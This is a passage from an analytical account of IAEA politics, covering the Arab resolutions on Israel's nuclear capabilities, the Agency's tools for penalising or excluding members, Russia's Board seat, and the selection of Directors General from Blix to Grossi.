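The counts for 2009 and 2010 come from Nurja and Crail's *IAEA Vote to Press Israel Falls Short* and from Ynetnews' *IAEA rejects Arab move targeting Israel*, which adds the abstentions. Nurja and Crail call 2009 the first success in nearly twenty years of trying. Davenport, in *Resolution on Israel Fails at IAEA*, likewise says that a similar text passed in 2009 "for the first time", but the 1987 vote shows that it was a revival. The 2013 result comes from Davenport's *IAEA Members Reject Israel Resolution*, the 2014 abstentions from Fox News, and the 2015 figures from The Times of Israel's *UN watchdog rejects oversight of Israel’s nuclear program*.

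Between 2009 and 2015 the sponsors lost six votes, while their opponents gained fifteen. Most of the extra opposition must therefore have come from new members or from governments that had previously abstained or been absent. In 2010, 54 of the 151 members did one or the other, with 23 abstaining and 31 absent.

Israel lobbied this group hard. In 2015 it sent diplomats to several capitals, as JTA reported, and Prime Minister Netanyahu said he had telephoned thirty world leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Resolution Calling Out Israel Fails* reports that Israel also formally objected to the item in a letter to Yukiya Amano, then Director General. According to an official quoted there, Israel proposed that the Arab League submit its text without asking for a debate or a vote. Egypt refused. Egypt's leading role was a change from the 1980s, as it had abstained on every roll call in September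 1982.

The Arab states do not seem to have put the text to a vote since 2015, but they have kept the subject on the agenda. It had its own item in the IAEA's *Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (2021) and again in September 2024. The 2024 discussion took up 76 numbered paragraphs of the IAEA's *Record of the Eighth Meeting* (2024), compared with 77 in 2015, the year of the heaviest defeat.

### A Middle East without nuclear weapons

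The sponsors present their text as a step towards a zone free of nuclear weapons, in which every state in the region would give them up under inspection. In the 2015 draft, they asked for an international conference on such a zone. According to the IAEA's record of the 2009 debate, they urged members to vote for the text "with a view to ridding the Middle East of nuclear weapons".

Israel says it wants a zone too, but one that the region's governments negotiate freely, on the model of Latin America's Treaty of Tlatelolco. It told the Conferences of 1981 and 1982 that resolutions against it would set back that effort. The United States argued similarly in 2010 that the Arab text could derail work on the zone and send a bad signal to Israeli–Palestinian peace talks. The disagreement is partly about order, since the Arab text calls on Israel to give up its weapons option by joining the NPT,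 while Israel wants to settle the terms with its neighbours first.

The Conference deals with safeguards across the Middle East under a separate item, and the votes on the two items differ sharply. In 2014 Egypt proposed a text calling on "all states in the region" to join the NPT. The Conference adopted it by 117 votes to none, with 13 abstentions, and at the same session rejected the text on Israel by 58 to 45. Israel was the only state in the region that had not joined, so the central demand was much the same. At least 72 governments voted for the regional text but did not support the one that named Israel.

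These 72 governments may have wanted to spare Israel embarrassment or avoid trouble with Washington. They may also have thought that a regional text was more likely to lead to talks. But their votes make it hard to read the defeats of 2013–15 as approval of Israel's nuclear policy.

### Resolutions on attacks

The draft that failed in 1982 would also have urged governments to work on a convention banning attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. The United States opposed the draft but not the principle. A few weeks later it proposed wording in the United Nations General Assembly under which any attack on such a facility "in violation of the Charter" would count as a serious threat to the IAEA's work. That condition left room for Israel's argument that it had attacked Osirak in self-defence, which the Charter permits. In 1985 Israel refused the agency's demand for a pledge not to attack its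 neighbours' nuclear facilities.

The question came back after the bombing of Iran in June 2025. At that September's Conference, American pressure reportedly led Iran, Russia and China to withdraw their joint draft on attacks on nuclear facilities. Iran's nuclear facilities were attacked again in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

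At the 2026 Conference, Iran demanded a "zero-tolerance policy" on attacks and called for the suspension of American membership, according to *Iran calls for ‘zero-tolerance’ policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026) by PressTV, an Iranian state outlet. The Conference does not appear to have adopted anything on the subject.

Members also failed to agree on any of the Conference's five traditional resolutions, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, as quoted by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. These resolutions give the Secretariat its yearly guidance on nuclear technology, safety, security, safeguards and technical cooperation. The delegates went home about twenty hours earlier than in 2025, when they had negotiated almost until Saturday morning. The mission did not say who was responsible, so its statement does not establish that the dispute over Iran was the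 only cause. The agency can carry on without the resolutions because its duties come from the Statute and from its agreements with states, but governments lost their main chance that year to tell the staff what they wanted.

The Board condemned the 1981 strike on Osirak in less than a week, but its resolutions on Iran of November 2025 and June 2026 did not mention the attacks there. In 1981 the agency had no complaint against Iraq, whereas the Board had already found Iran in non-compliance. That is a reason to keep pressing Iran, but it does not explain why the Board could not also object to the bombing of sites under safeguards. The probable reason is that the United States, which had condemned the Osirak strike in the Security Council, took part in the bombing of 2025.

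### Whose double standard?

Arab governments complain that they have renounced nuclear weapons and opened their nuclear material to inspectors, while Israel has done neither. Almost everyone believes Israel has nuclear weapons, though it has never confirmed this. The Board's long pursuit of Iran over traces of uranium makes the contrast look worse.

Israel argues that it cannot legally be in breach of the NPT because it never joined the treaty. In 1981 its delegate complained that the Conference had singled Israel out while ignoring members that did not honour commitments they had made. The later Arab texts also named only Israel, although India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons outside the NPT as well.

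Both sides have a point. Israel is right that it has not breached the NPT, and the Board could not treat it like Iran without inventing an obligation. But the resolutions on Israel's nuclear capabilities asked it to accept a new commitment and did not accuse it of breaking an old one, so Israel's legal argument does not fully answer them. The argument also implies that a country can avoid the agency's scrutiny by refusing to sign the treaty, which is what Arab governments resent.

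In 1982 the US delegate argued that these disputes distracted a technical body from its work, and that excluding the parties to a conflict made no sense if the UN system was to help resolve it. Iraq's delegate replied that the Statute does not mention a principle of universal membership and expressly provides for suspension. He also said it was illogical for the United States to threaten to wreck the agency to protect one member. An agency employee told The Christian Science Monitor that the walkout had "led to more politicking, much more".

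The American argument is persuasive against expelling Israel, since inspectors would then have even less chance of seeing its plants. Several Latin American governments that had condemned the bombing made the same point. The argument is less persuasive against a non-binding text on the NPT, because the American delegate said in 1982 that his government favoured full safeguards everywhere.

### What the resolutions changed

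None of this brought Israel closer to joining the NPT or accepting wider safeguards. The only material penalty was the loss of technical assistance worth about $145,000 a year. The United States stopped payments to the agency in 1982, and by the following February the agency had lost a hundred times that amount.

The credentials vote had the most lasting effect, though not the one Iraq wanted. Israel's opponents learned that they could win a vote against Israel and lose the agency's largest contributor, the United States. Congress has used its funding bills ever since to make US contributions depend on Israel being allowed to participate. Israel has kept its place in the Conference. The Arab states' later texts avoided the question of membership, which made them safer to vote for but also easy for Israel to ignore.

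Those texts did keep Israel's nuclear programme under discussion in a body where Israel had to answer. But once the sponsors began to lose, each vote gave Israel a victory to celebrate. NDTV reported that Netanyahu welcomed the 2014 defeat, and The Times of Israel called the larger defeat in 2015 a rare instance of support for Israel in a UN body.

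## How member states are excluded or penalised

In September 2026 Iran called, without success, for the United States' membership to be suspended. The Statute has no procedure for expelling a member, and the Conference seems never to have used its power to suspend one. Governments have mostly relied on lesser penalties, some of them improvised from procedures meant for other purposes.

| Tool | Who decides | Majority | Main uses |
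|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting assistance (Article XII.C) | Board | Simple | North Korea, 1994 |
| Loss of vote for arrears (Article XIX.A) | Automatic, but the Conference can make exceptions | None needed | 23 members in September 2025 |
| Suspension for persistent violation (Article XIX.B) | Conference, on the Board's recommendation | Two-thirds in the Conference | Apparently never |
| Rejecting credentials | Conference | Simple | South Africa, 1979; Israel, 1982 |
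| Refusing a Board seat | Board for designated seats, Conference for elected ones | Simple | South Africa, 1977 |
| Recognising a different government | Board and Conference, each for its own meetings | Simple | China, 1971 |

### Cutting assistance

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute lets the Board cut assistance to a state in breach, whether it comes from the agency or from other members, so on paper the Board could direct one government to stop helping another. The drafters were thinking of countries that would receive reactors and fuel through agency projects and would be badly hurt by losing this help. Most assistance today consists of training, equipment and expert advice, and a country with its own nuclear industry can manage without it.

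The Board used this power against North Korea in June 1994, a year after it had referred the country to the Security Council. North Korea had begun unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. On 10 June the Board suspended all the agency's assistance except medical aid. Three days later North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the agency.

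A member can leave easily, because Article XVIII requires only written notice to the United States, which keeps the treaty documents, and sets no waiting period. A departing member still owes its contribution for that year and remains bound by any contracts for agency projects. When North Korea left the agency, its safeguards agreement also remained in force, because it depended on membership of the NPT, not the agency. North Korea disputed its remaining obligations to the inspectors, but it did not announce its final withdrawal from the NPT until January 2003.

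Iran's case in 2007 looks similar but had a different legal basis. In December 2006 the Security Council, in Resolution 1737, limited the agency's technical cooperation with Iran to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. The Secretariat reviewed the 55 projects in which Iran took part, and in March 2007 the Board agreed by consensus to stop or restrict 22 of them. Governments that might have resisted a penalty devised by the agency could accept this one because it carried out a binding Security Council decision.

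The Board has not applied to Iran the measure it used against North Korea, although it arguably could. The resolution in IAEA (2026) recalls that the Board made its 2025 finding of non-compliance "in the context of Article XII.C", and a year later Iran had still not corrected the non-compliance. The sponsors pursued a referral to the Security Council instead.

### Who lost their votes over arrears

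A member that is two years in arrears loses its vote automatically. The General Conference can still let it vote if the member failed to pay for reasons beyond its control.

The Secretariat makes it fairly easy for members to recover a lost vote. In February 2025 it wrote to every member without a vote and stated the minimum payment needed to restore it. Six members paid, and four more did so after a final reminder in July, according to the IAEA's *Rapport sur les mesures prises pour faciliter le versement des contributions* (2025). The Dominican Republic agreed a ten-year payment plan in 2023 and keeps its vote as long as it pays the instalments. In September 2025, 23 members, about one in eight, still had no vote. Fourteen of them were African, and most of the others were also poor or at war.

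This list helps identify the Board member that could not vote on Iran's referral on 9 September 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that one of the 35 members was in arrears but did not name it. It was almost certainly Venezuela, the only member of that Board on the 2025 list. When the Board had previously voted on Iran, in June 2026, AP's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities* also mentioned one unnamed member in arrears, while Oman Observer and the Kurdish outlet Rudaw both named Venezuela as the member barred from voting. Venezuela could have paid over the summer, but then another Board member would have had to fall two years behind at the same time.

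Venezuela also fell behind on its UN dues. By February 2026 it was one of nine countries without a vote in the UN General Assembly, which has a similar two-year rule (Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026)). In earlier years its government said American sanctions had prevented it from paying. If that was true, one member's sanctions had helped cause another to lose its vote, which is the kind of case the exception in Article XIX.A could cover. The Conference would have to be convinced that Venezuela could not pay, and had not simply chosen to spend the money on something else.

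A member without a vote can still hold a Board seat. The 2024 Conference elected Venezuela without holding a ballot, according to the IAEA's record. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024) reports that Venezuela did not vote on Iran two months later. Venezuela's term ran until 2026, so Latin America had one fewer vote than seats for at least part of that time. Nigeria, which the Conference elected in September 2026, was on the list of members without a vote a year earlier, and it will also sit on the Board without one unless it has since paid.

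Venezuela's vote would not have changed the result in June or September. It might have changed the result of a closer vote, since Venezuela's government voted against the Board's resolutions on Iran in 2005, 2006 and 2009.

### Suspension, the unused penalty

Suspension under Article XIX.B is the nearest thing to expulsion. If all 182 members voted, 61 could block the two-thirds majority it requires.

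South Africa probably came closer to suspension than any other member. The Board recommended suspending it in 1987, but shortly before the Conference, President P. W. Botha announced that his government was willing to discuss joining the NPT. The Conference put off its decision. South Africa did not join for another four years, so the announcement gave it much more time. The other serious attempt, against Israel in 1982, fell four votes short.

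The wording also makes suspension difficult, because a member must persistently break the agency's own rules. Apartheid or the invasion of another country is not enough by itself. Iran fits the description better than most, but proposing its suspension would lead to a contested vote that needs two-thirds of the Conference, and suspending it would remove Iran's rights as a member without giving inspectors any new inspection rights. North Korea left the agency before members had time to try suspending it.

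### Credentials, seats and rival governments

South Africa's opponents had more success with procedures that require only a simple majority. In June 1977 the Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa as the most advanced member in Africa. This was hard to defend on technical grounds, since South Africa was a major uranium producer, was building a nuclear power station at Koeberg and had developed its own enrichment process, whereas Egypt had a small research reactor. The Board was really responding to apartheid, and perhaps also to the suspicion that South Africa wanted a bomb. The Statute does not define "most advanced", so no rule prevented the Board from doing this.

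In December 1979 the Conference, meeting in New Delhi, rejected the credentials of South Africa's delegation. A similar vote excluded Israel for the last hour or so of the 1982 session, but that exclusion then lapsed. South Africa stayed away from the Conference until apartheid had ended. It returned in the mid-1990s under an elected government and recovered its designated seat soon afterwards. The outcomes differed because the United States stopped its payments over Israel's exclusion, while hardly any government would use its influence to get South Africa back in.

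The Conference still approves credentials every year, after its General Committee has examined them. In 2024 it adopted the resolution on credentials, and Egypt, Germany, Jordan and Iran made statements, according to the IAEA's record. The agenda item regularly lets governments record an objection without forcing a vote.

A dispute over credentials can also concern which government represents a country. Mayhew found that this question arose in 1956, before the agency existed, when Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union wanted the People's Republic of China invited to the conference on the Statute instead of the Republic of China, the government on Taiwan. Taiwan's government took the seat and kept it until 1971. That October the UN General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's only lawful representative, and in December the Board did the same.

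Legally, the Board had changed who represented China rather than expelled a member, so a simple majority was enough and no one had to show that Taiwan had violated anything. In practice, Taiwan lost every right of membership at once, a heavier penalty than South Africa or Israel ever received. Beijing did not take up membership until 1984, so for twelve years no government represented China in the agency.

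An IAEA document list shows that in August 2025 a request to restore Afghanistan's vote came from the embassy of the "Islamic Republic of Afghanistan", the name of the government the Taliban overthrew in 2021. Afghanistan was still among the 23 members without a vote that September. An embassy that represents a fallen government may struggle to raise the money to restore the vote, while the government that controls the country has little reason to pay for a vote that its rivals would cast.

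### Why Russia kept its seat

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukrainian officials called for Russia to lose its rights in the IAEA, but the Board has designated Russia as a member again each June. In its *EU Statement on designation of members to serve on the Board* (2024), the European Union objected that a designated member was carrying out a full-scale invasion of its neighbour. It called the situation "unacceptable" in its *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025) and again in a 2026 statement published by the EEAS. Each time, it also "took note" of the decision and acknowledged that it rested on Article VI, which bases designation only on how advanced a country's nuclear technology is.

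The South African precedent shows that the Board could have ignored that criterion, but the Statute's rules for allocating seats would have made Russia harder to remove. South Africa held the seat reserved for the most advanced country in Africa, so the Board only had to name another African state. Russia is almost certainly one of the ten most advanced members in the world. If the Board left it out of the ten, Eastern Europe would probably have no country among them, and the Board would then have to designate the most advanced country in that area, which by any ordinary measure is Russia. The Board would have to pass over Russia twice, most plausibly giving the Eastern European seat to Ukraine.

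Russia's opponents could conceivably find the votes to deny it a seat, since a simple majority decides and undecided governments could abstain. But the other designated members have reasons not to try, because once the Board refuses one government a seat over its conduct, it might do the same to any of them. The United States would be an obvious candidate after bombing safeguarded sites in Iran, and India and China have disputes with neighbours who sometimes sit on the Board. Keeping designation automatic protects all thirteen of them, including the five or so that most dislike Russia's presence.

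Russia has done worse where the whole membership votes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, also reserves some seats on its governing council for leading countries, those "of chief importance in air transport". But its assembly of all members fills these seats by secret ballot every three years. In October 2022 Russia received 80 votes when it needed 86, and lost its seat. Russia was about as important to aviation as to nuclear power, and both agencies were dealing with the same invasion of Ukraine. But ICAO members could vote against Russia in secret without having to propose anything, while at the IAEA someone would have had to challenge an established list in front of the Russian governor.

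It is unclear whether excluding Russia from the Board would have been wise. The seat gives Russia a vote and a platform but no veto, and Russia has been on the losing side of every recent vote on Iran.

### Does exclusion change conduct?

The best evidence that penalties work comes from members in arrears. Ten of them paid enough in 2025 to recover their votes, all within months of being told how much they had to pay. Some might have paid anyway, but the timing suggests that the reminders helped. Members in arrears lose their votes automatically, know exactly what they must do to recover them, and can pay without admitting to anything.

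The record on nuclear weapons is much poorer. South Africa lost its seat on the Board in 1977 and then built six nuclear weapons. It dismantled them around 1990, when the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and F. W. de Klerk's government was preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid. Wider isolation, including trade sanctions, probably contributed, and the wish to rejoin international bodies may have made joining the NPT more attractive. The loss of the Board seat probably mattered little by comparison. South Africa's clearest response to a threat from the agency was Botha's announcement in 1987, which promised only talks.

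Iran continued to enrich uranium after losing technical cooperation, and had almost 3,000 centrifuges running at Natanz by the end of 2007. North Korea left the IAEA after losing its assistance. In both cases, the loss was too small to outweigh what the government thought it gained from its nuclear programme. The Board still had good reason to cut assistance, since doing so could set an example for other states and continuing to give nuclear aid to a state in breach would have looked absurd. But this is not evidence that cutting assistance changes the recipient's mind.

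### Does it cost the agency access?

Opponents of exclusion often warn that it will shut out inspectors. They can point to North Korea, and in September 2026 Iran made the same argument about its referral. Two days before the vote, Iran warned that it would retaliate, Murphy reported. The day after the vote, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that the agency's "political moves" would push countries out of the NPT (Elwelly 2026, *Iran says IAEA moves will push countries to exit NPT*).

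The warning is less convincing as a general rule. Taiwan lost its membership altogether, but inspectors kept visiting its reactors under an arrangement involving the United States, which supplied its nuclear technology and could insist on inspections. South Africa's safeguarded reactors also stayed under inspection after it was refused a Board seat in 1977. Inspectors had never had access to its enrichment plant, where it made the material for its bombs, so the refusal did not reduce their access there.

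The agency's inspectors stayed at Yongbyon even after North Korea withdrew from the agency. Under a deal that North Korea made with the United States in October 1994, they monitored a freeze on its plutonium programme until December 2002. They could not carry out all the inspections that the safeguards agreement required, but North Korea had been refusing some of those before the Board cut its aid. North Korea let the inspectors stay because the deal offered it fuel oil and new reactors, and it expelled them when the deal collapsed.

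In Iran, too, inspectors had lost access to the bombed sites more than a year before the referral. Iran could still end their remaining access, such as visits to Bushehr, and leaving the NPT would in time end the legal basis for most inspections. If Iran left the IAEA but stayed in the NPT, that legal basis would remain, because its safeguards agreement lasts as long as it is a party to the treaty.

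## How the Director General is chosen

Appointing a Director General takes a two-thirds majority of the Board, while reporting a state to the Security Council takes only a simple majority. If all 35 governors vote, a candidate needs 24 votes, more than either the Western states or the developing countries normally have. Contests have therefore ended with a compromise candidate, or with the stronger candidate wearing down the last few opponents.

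Six people have held the post. Rauf (2019), in *The IAEA*, gives the terms of the first five.

| Director General | Country | In office | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Cole | United States | 1957–61 | 1 |
| Sigvard Eklund | Sweden | 1961–81 | 5 |
| Hans Blix | Sweden | 1981–97 | 4 |
| Mohamed ElBaradei | Egypt | 1997–2009 | 3 |
| Yukiya Amano | Japan | 2009–19 | Died during his third |
| Rafael Grossi | Argentina | Since 2019 | In his second |

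### Nominations, ballots and approval

The Statute says only that the Board appoints the Director General for four years with the General Conference's approval, so the Board has had to work out the rest itself. In June 1991 it adopted the timetable printed in the IAEA's *Rule and Policy on the Appointment of the Director General* (1991). In September of the year before a term ends, the Board authorises its Chair to write to all members, tell them whether the present Director General is available for another term, and invite nominations. An incumbent who is available becomes a candidate automatically. The Chair consults governments early the next year, the Board makes the appointment in June, and the Conference approves it in September.

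Any member state can nominate a candidate, including a citizen of another country. If the Chair finds a consensus on one candidate, the Board can appoint that person without a ballot. Otherwise, it may hold informal straw polls to show which candidates have a chance. In 2019, the candidates also answered questions at a meeting open to all members (IAEA 2019).

The formal ballots are secret. Mining Weekly's *The secretive election of the world’s top nuclear peacekeeper* describes how the ambassadors meet in a sealed chamber and put paper ballots into a wooden box one by one, with two lawyers as witnesses. Rauf sets out the sequence that the Board agreed for 2019, which it had also followed in 2009:

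1. Each governor votes for one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, until only two are left. Anyone who receives two-thirds of the votes wins at once.
2. The last two candidates face each other in up to three more ballots.
3. If neither reaches two-thirds, the governors choose a "leading candidate" by simple majority. They then vote yes or no on that person alone, or abstain. The candidate still needs two-thirds.
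4. If the leading candidate fails, the other candidate gets the same kind of vote.
5. If both fail, the Chair calls for new nominations. Governments can nominate the losers again.

The Board then meets in open session and appoints the winner, normally by acclamation. The Conference needs only a simple majority to approve the choice and usually does so without a vote.

An incumbent who wants another term needs two-thirds as well, but the Statute does not limit the number of terms. In 1990 the Philippines proposed a limit of two. The next year its delegate complained to the Board that all the Directors General had come from two Western countries, and that the designated members' permanent places gave them something close to a veto. France replied that it would not support any limit. Most of the governors the Chair consulted did not want to restrict their choice in advance, so the Board adopted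 the timetable and left the number of terms open. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN bodies are managed, recommended a two-term limit for the agency in 2012, but the Board had not adopted one by 2019, according to Rauf.

Rauf also wants the Board to set rules for dismissing a Director General, which would forbid dismissal over safeguards findings. He points to the OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, whose members dismissed Director-General José Bustani in 2002 under pressure from the United States.

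### Blix and ElBaradei: two compromises

When Eklund retired in 1981, many developing countries wanted Domingo Siazon of the Philippines to succeed him. The main Western candidate was Hans-Hilger Haunschild, a senior West German official. Neither could get a two-thirds majority, and the deadlock lasted into that September's General Conference. The Board settled on Blix, a former Swedish foreign minister.

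In return, developing countries got a recommendation from the 1981 Conference that the Board give particular consideration to candidates from developing areas after the current Director General's term. The Conference repeated the recommendation in 1985 and 1989, and each time Blix stayed on. Because it applied only after the current term, governments could support the principle without applying it to the sitting Director General.

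In 1997 the first candidates again failed to win enough support, and the Board called for new names. The governments that wanted an African or Arab Director General and those that wanted an experienced insider could agree on ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer on Blix's senior staff. Egypt's government had backed another diplomat, but ElBaradei had American support and won by a very large majority.

Neither man became a reliable ally of the governments that had chosen him. Blix helped bring the United States back to the agency in 1983, and in 1993 he demanded the special inspection in North Korea. ElBaradei broke with Washington much more publicly.

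### ElBaradei, Iraq and the attempt to replace him

On 7 March 2003, with American and British troops gathered around Iraq, ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. He also said that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. His findings contradicted one of the main American arguments for war. The United States invaded thirteen days later, and its own search teams afterwards found no such programme.

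The Bush administration also thought ElBaradei was too soft on Iran, whose conduct he had avoided calling "non-compliance" in 2003. As his second term neared its end, American officials looked for someone to replace him. According to press reports at the time, they sounded out Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, and searched intercepted calls between ElBaradei and Iranian diplomats for material to use against him. Downer did not stand, and by the deadline at the end of 2004 nobody else had been nominated.

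The official US reason was that heads of international organisations should serve only two terms. The rule is sensible, but the timing made it look like a pretext. Eklund had served five terms and Blix four. Rauf, who worked for ElBaradei, says that governments were not discussing term limits in 2005 and calls the episode "political machinations".

ElBaradei needed a two-thirds majority even without a rival, and the nomination process would start again if he fell short (IAEA, 2005). To block him, the United States therefore needed only eleven other governments to vote against him. It apparently could not find them, and in June 2005 it dropped its opposition and the Board reappointed him by consensus. He and the agency shared the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

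A two-thirds rule lets a large enough minority block a candidate. This did not help the United States in this case, because few other governments wanted to punish a Director General who had been right about Iraq.

### 2009: one abstention

The contest to succeed ElBaradei is the best documented, because American diplomats in Vienna reported the ballots to Washington in cables that WikiLeaks later published. Japan nominated Amano, its ambassador to the agency, and South Africa nominated its governor, Abdul Samad Minty. In *Nuclear watchdog elects Japanese diplomat as its leader*, Damianova described a competition between the West, which wanted the agency to concentrate on countries such as Iran and Syria, and developing nations, which cared more about disarmament and access to nuclear technology.

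The Board's Chair, Taous Feroukhi of Algeria, found no consensus on either man and called a vote for 26 and 27 March. Amano won 20 or 21 votes in the first day's ballots. Japan lobbied twenty Board members that night, and its prime minister telephoned President Lula of Brazil and asked, unsuccessfully, for an abstention. The lobbying gained Amano two or three votes, according to the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG* (2009), but he still fell one vote short.

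Feroukhi called for new nominations, and five candidates entered the next contest. After a straw poll, only Amano, Minty and Luis Echávarri of Spain remained for the formal ballots on 2 July.

| Ballot | Result | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March, choice of leading candidate | Amano 23, Minty 12 | Simple majority |
| 27 March, yes or no on Amano | 22 yes, 12 no, 1 abstention | 23 |
| 27 March, yes or no on Minty | 15 yes, 19 no, 1 abstention | 23 |
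| 2 July, three candidates | Amano 20, Minty 10, Echávarri 5 | 24 |
| 2 July, three ballots between the last two | Amano 23, Minty 12 each time | 24 |
| 2 July, choice of leading candidate | Amano 23, Minty 12 | Simple majority |
| 2 July, yes or no on Amano | 23 yes, 11 no, 1 abstention | 23 |

Abstentions do not count as votes. When all 35 governors chose between Amano and Minty, two-thirds was 23.3, so Amano needed 24 votes. When one governor abstained, two-thirds of the remaining 34 was 22.7, so he needed only 23. Amano's support did not grow between the morning and afternoon of 2 July; he won because one of Minty's supporters abstained.

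An abstention had not helped Amano in March because it came from his own side. A governor who had preferred him to Minty as leading candidate then abstained instead of voting yes, so Amano needed one fewer vote but also had one fewer. If one of Minty's twelve supporters had also abstained, only 33 votes would have counted, and Amano's 22 would have been exactly two-thirds.

The diplomats also tried to work out who had voted for whom. In the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG Race* (2009), they wrote that Russia and Spain had switched from Echávarri to Minty to block Amano, while Echávarri's other three supporters, all from the EU, had moved to Amano. They first guessed that India might have helped Amano in the last vote. But a week later, Amano attributed Argentina's abstention to American influence and said that Japan's foreign minister had thanked the US Secretary of State for it.

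Because the ballot is secret, even the winning side could not be sure how each government had voted. Japan had promises from about 24 governments in March, but Amano concluded from the first day's ballots that "some are lying". After the July vote, Japan could identify only ten of the twelve governments that had voted for Minty. Secrecy lets a government promise its vote to both sides. It also protects a small country from retaliation by the loser, which was a real concern. After the March vote, Minty's deputy privately warned the Americans of "consequences" in other nuclear talks, including those on fuel supply. South Africa voted against the Russian fuel reserve that November, although it also objected to such schemes on principle.

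### Deals behind the ballots

Rauf thinks the yes-or-no vote on a leading candidate invites back-room deals, because supporters know how many votes they lack and have time to look for them. He would prefer one last ballot without a break, followed by new nominations if nobody wins. The lobbying in March and the abstention in July fit his description. But on 2 July his method would probably have produced another 23 to 12 vote and a third contest, whereas the yes-or-no vote let one government stop blocking Amano by abstaining, without having to vote for him.

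The Joint Inspection Unit had heard allegations from across the UN system that candidates or their governments offered delegates trips, gifts, jobs and voluntary contributions in return for votes. Rauf wants the Board to ban such offers. In 2009 American diplomats wrote in cables of a Japanese "dowry" for the agency after Amano's victory, and a Japanese official was trying to get a first instalment of $2.4 million released. The cables don't show that this money bought a vote, and it would have gone to the agency, not to other governments. Still, a rich country can make its candidate more attractive with such money, and South Africa could hardly have matched it.

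Senior posts matter more, because the Director General controls them. US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG* (2009) reports that Amano had lunch with the American chargé d'affaires a week after his selection and said Russia insisted on keeping the post of deputy for nuclear energy. He advised the United States to keep the post of deputy for management, since others were waiting to take it and Washington would never get it back. Developing countries traditionally held the post of deputy for technical cooperation. Under Article VII the Director General is supposed to choose staff mainly for their efficiency, competence and integrity, but in practice he also has to satisfy governments that regard certain jobs as theirs.

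Amano promised during his campaign not to seek a third term. But he was reluctant to discuss term limits because he feared that developing countries would demand a say over his deputies in exchange for a formal rule. The Board did not adopt a rule, and it did not object when he began a third term in 2017.

### The cables and the 2011 annex

US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA* (2009) reports that about two months after his selection, Amano told the American ambassador that he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including Iran and senior appointments. The quoted phrase is an American diplomat's summary, not a quotation from Amano. Amano also said he would have to make concessions to the Group of 77, which required him to be fair-minded and independent. He may well have exaggerated how much he agreed with the United States, since he was newly chosen and thanking his most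 powerful supporter.

The Americans welcomed the months before Amano took office as a chance to "shape Amano's thinking" before he met the agency's bureaucracy. Members promise in the Statute not to try to influence the Director General in his duties. That promise may not strictly have applied before Amano started the job, but it was plainly meant to prevent this kind of influence.

He also intended to replace Rauf with someone whose thinking was closer to his own, and the Americans approved. Rauf, who left the post in 2011, therefore had a personal reason to be critical when he later wrote about how governments choose Directors General, but much of what he says about deal-making agrees with the cables.

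Amano saw his job differently from ElBaradei. He said that the agency was a party to Iran's safeguards agreement and could not also act as an intermediary between Iran and other governments. He acted on this view in November 2011, when he attached a long annex to his report on Iran. The annex set out evidence, some of it from more than ten governments, that Iran had worked on designing a nuclear weapon. The agency judged the information credible overall and concluded that Iran had run a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some of the work might have continued. ElBaradei had resisted Western pressure to publish a similar analysis by the agency's staff. Ten days after Amano's report, the Board adopted a resolution demanding answers from Iran.

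Critics thought Amano had published the annex in return for American support in 2009. Robert Kelley, a former senior inspector, argued that some of the evidence was old or thin and warned against repeating the mistakes over Iraq. Given the cables, it is reasonable to ask whether Amano would have been as willing to publish intelligence that embarrassed Washington. But the cables do not show that he changed any conclusion, and the annex's main claim has held up. Grossi's report of May 2025 also described an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The evidence for work after that period was always weaker.

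The 2009 contest probably mattered more than anything the Americans said to Amano afterwards. They did not need to instruct him, because they had backed a candidate who already agreed with them about Iran. The rule against outside instructions cannot stop governments from choosing a Director General for his opinions. He may still disappoint the governments that backed him, as ElBaradei disappointed the United States after it supported him in 1997.

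### 2019: an unexpected vacancy

Amano died on 18 July 2019, midway through his third term, and the agency kept his death secret for four days. The Statute does not say who takes over when the post falls vacant. The Board elected Cornel Feruta, a Romanian diplomat, as acting Director General. Feruta was the agency's chief coordinator and had stood in for Amano during his months of illness, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Leadership Opens After Amano Death* (2019).

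Governments first argued about the timetable. The United States wanted a permanent successor to Amano by the General Conference in September. Russia's ambassador tweeted that it would be "impossible to arrange credible election" so quickly, according to Global Memo's *IAEA Contest Follows Amano’s Sudden Passing* (2019). On 1 August, the Board agreed on a compromise under which nominations would close on 5 September, with the aim of making an appointment in October.

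Feruta stood for the permanent job himself. His opponents were Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador to the agency, Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso and Marta Žiaková of Slovakia. Washington reportedly preferred Grossi. The IAEA published the results as the contest went on:

| Vote in October 2019 | Grossi | Feruta | Zerbo | Žiaková |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw poll | 15 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| First formal ballot | 15 | 14 | 5 | – |
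| Second ballot | 16 | 17 | – | – |
| Next published ballot | 20 | 14 | – | – |

After Zerbo's elimination, Feruta briefly took the lead. In the next published ballot he lost three votes and Grossi gained four, so at least three governments must have changed their votes. Grossi received 24 votes in the final ballot, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints its sixth director general*. That was enough to win even if all 35 governors had voted. The Board appointed him by acclamation on 30 October, and the General Conference approved him in a special session on 2 December, the day before he took office.

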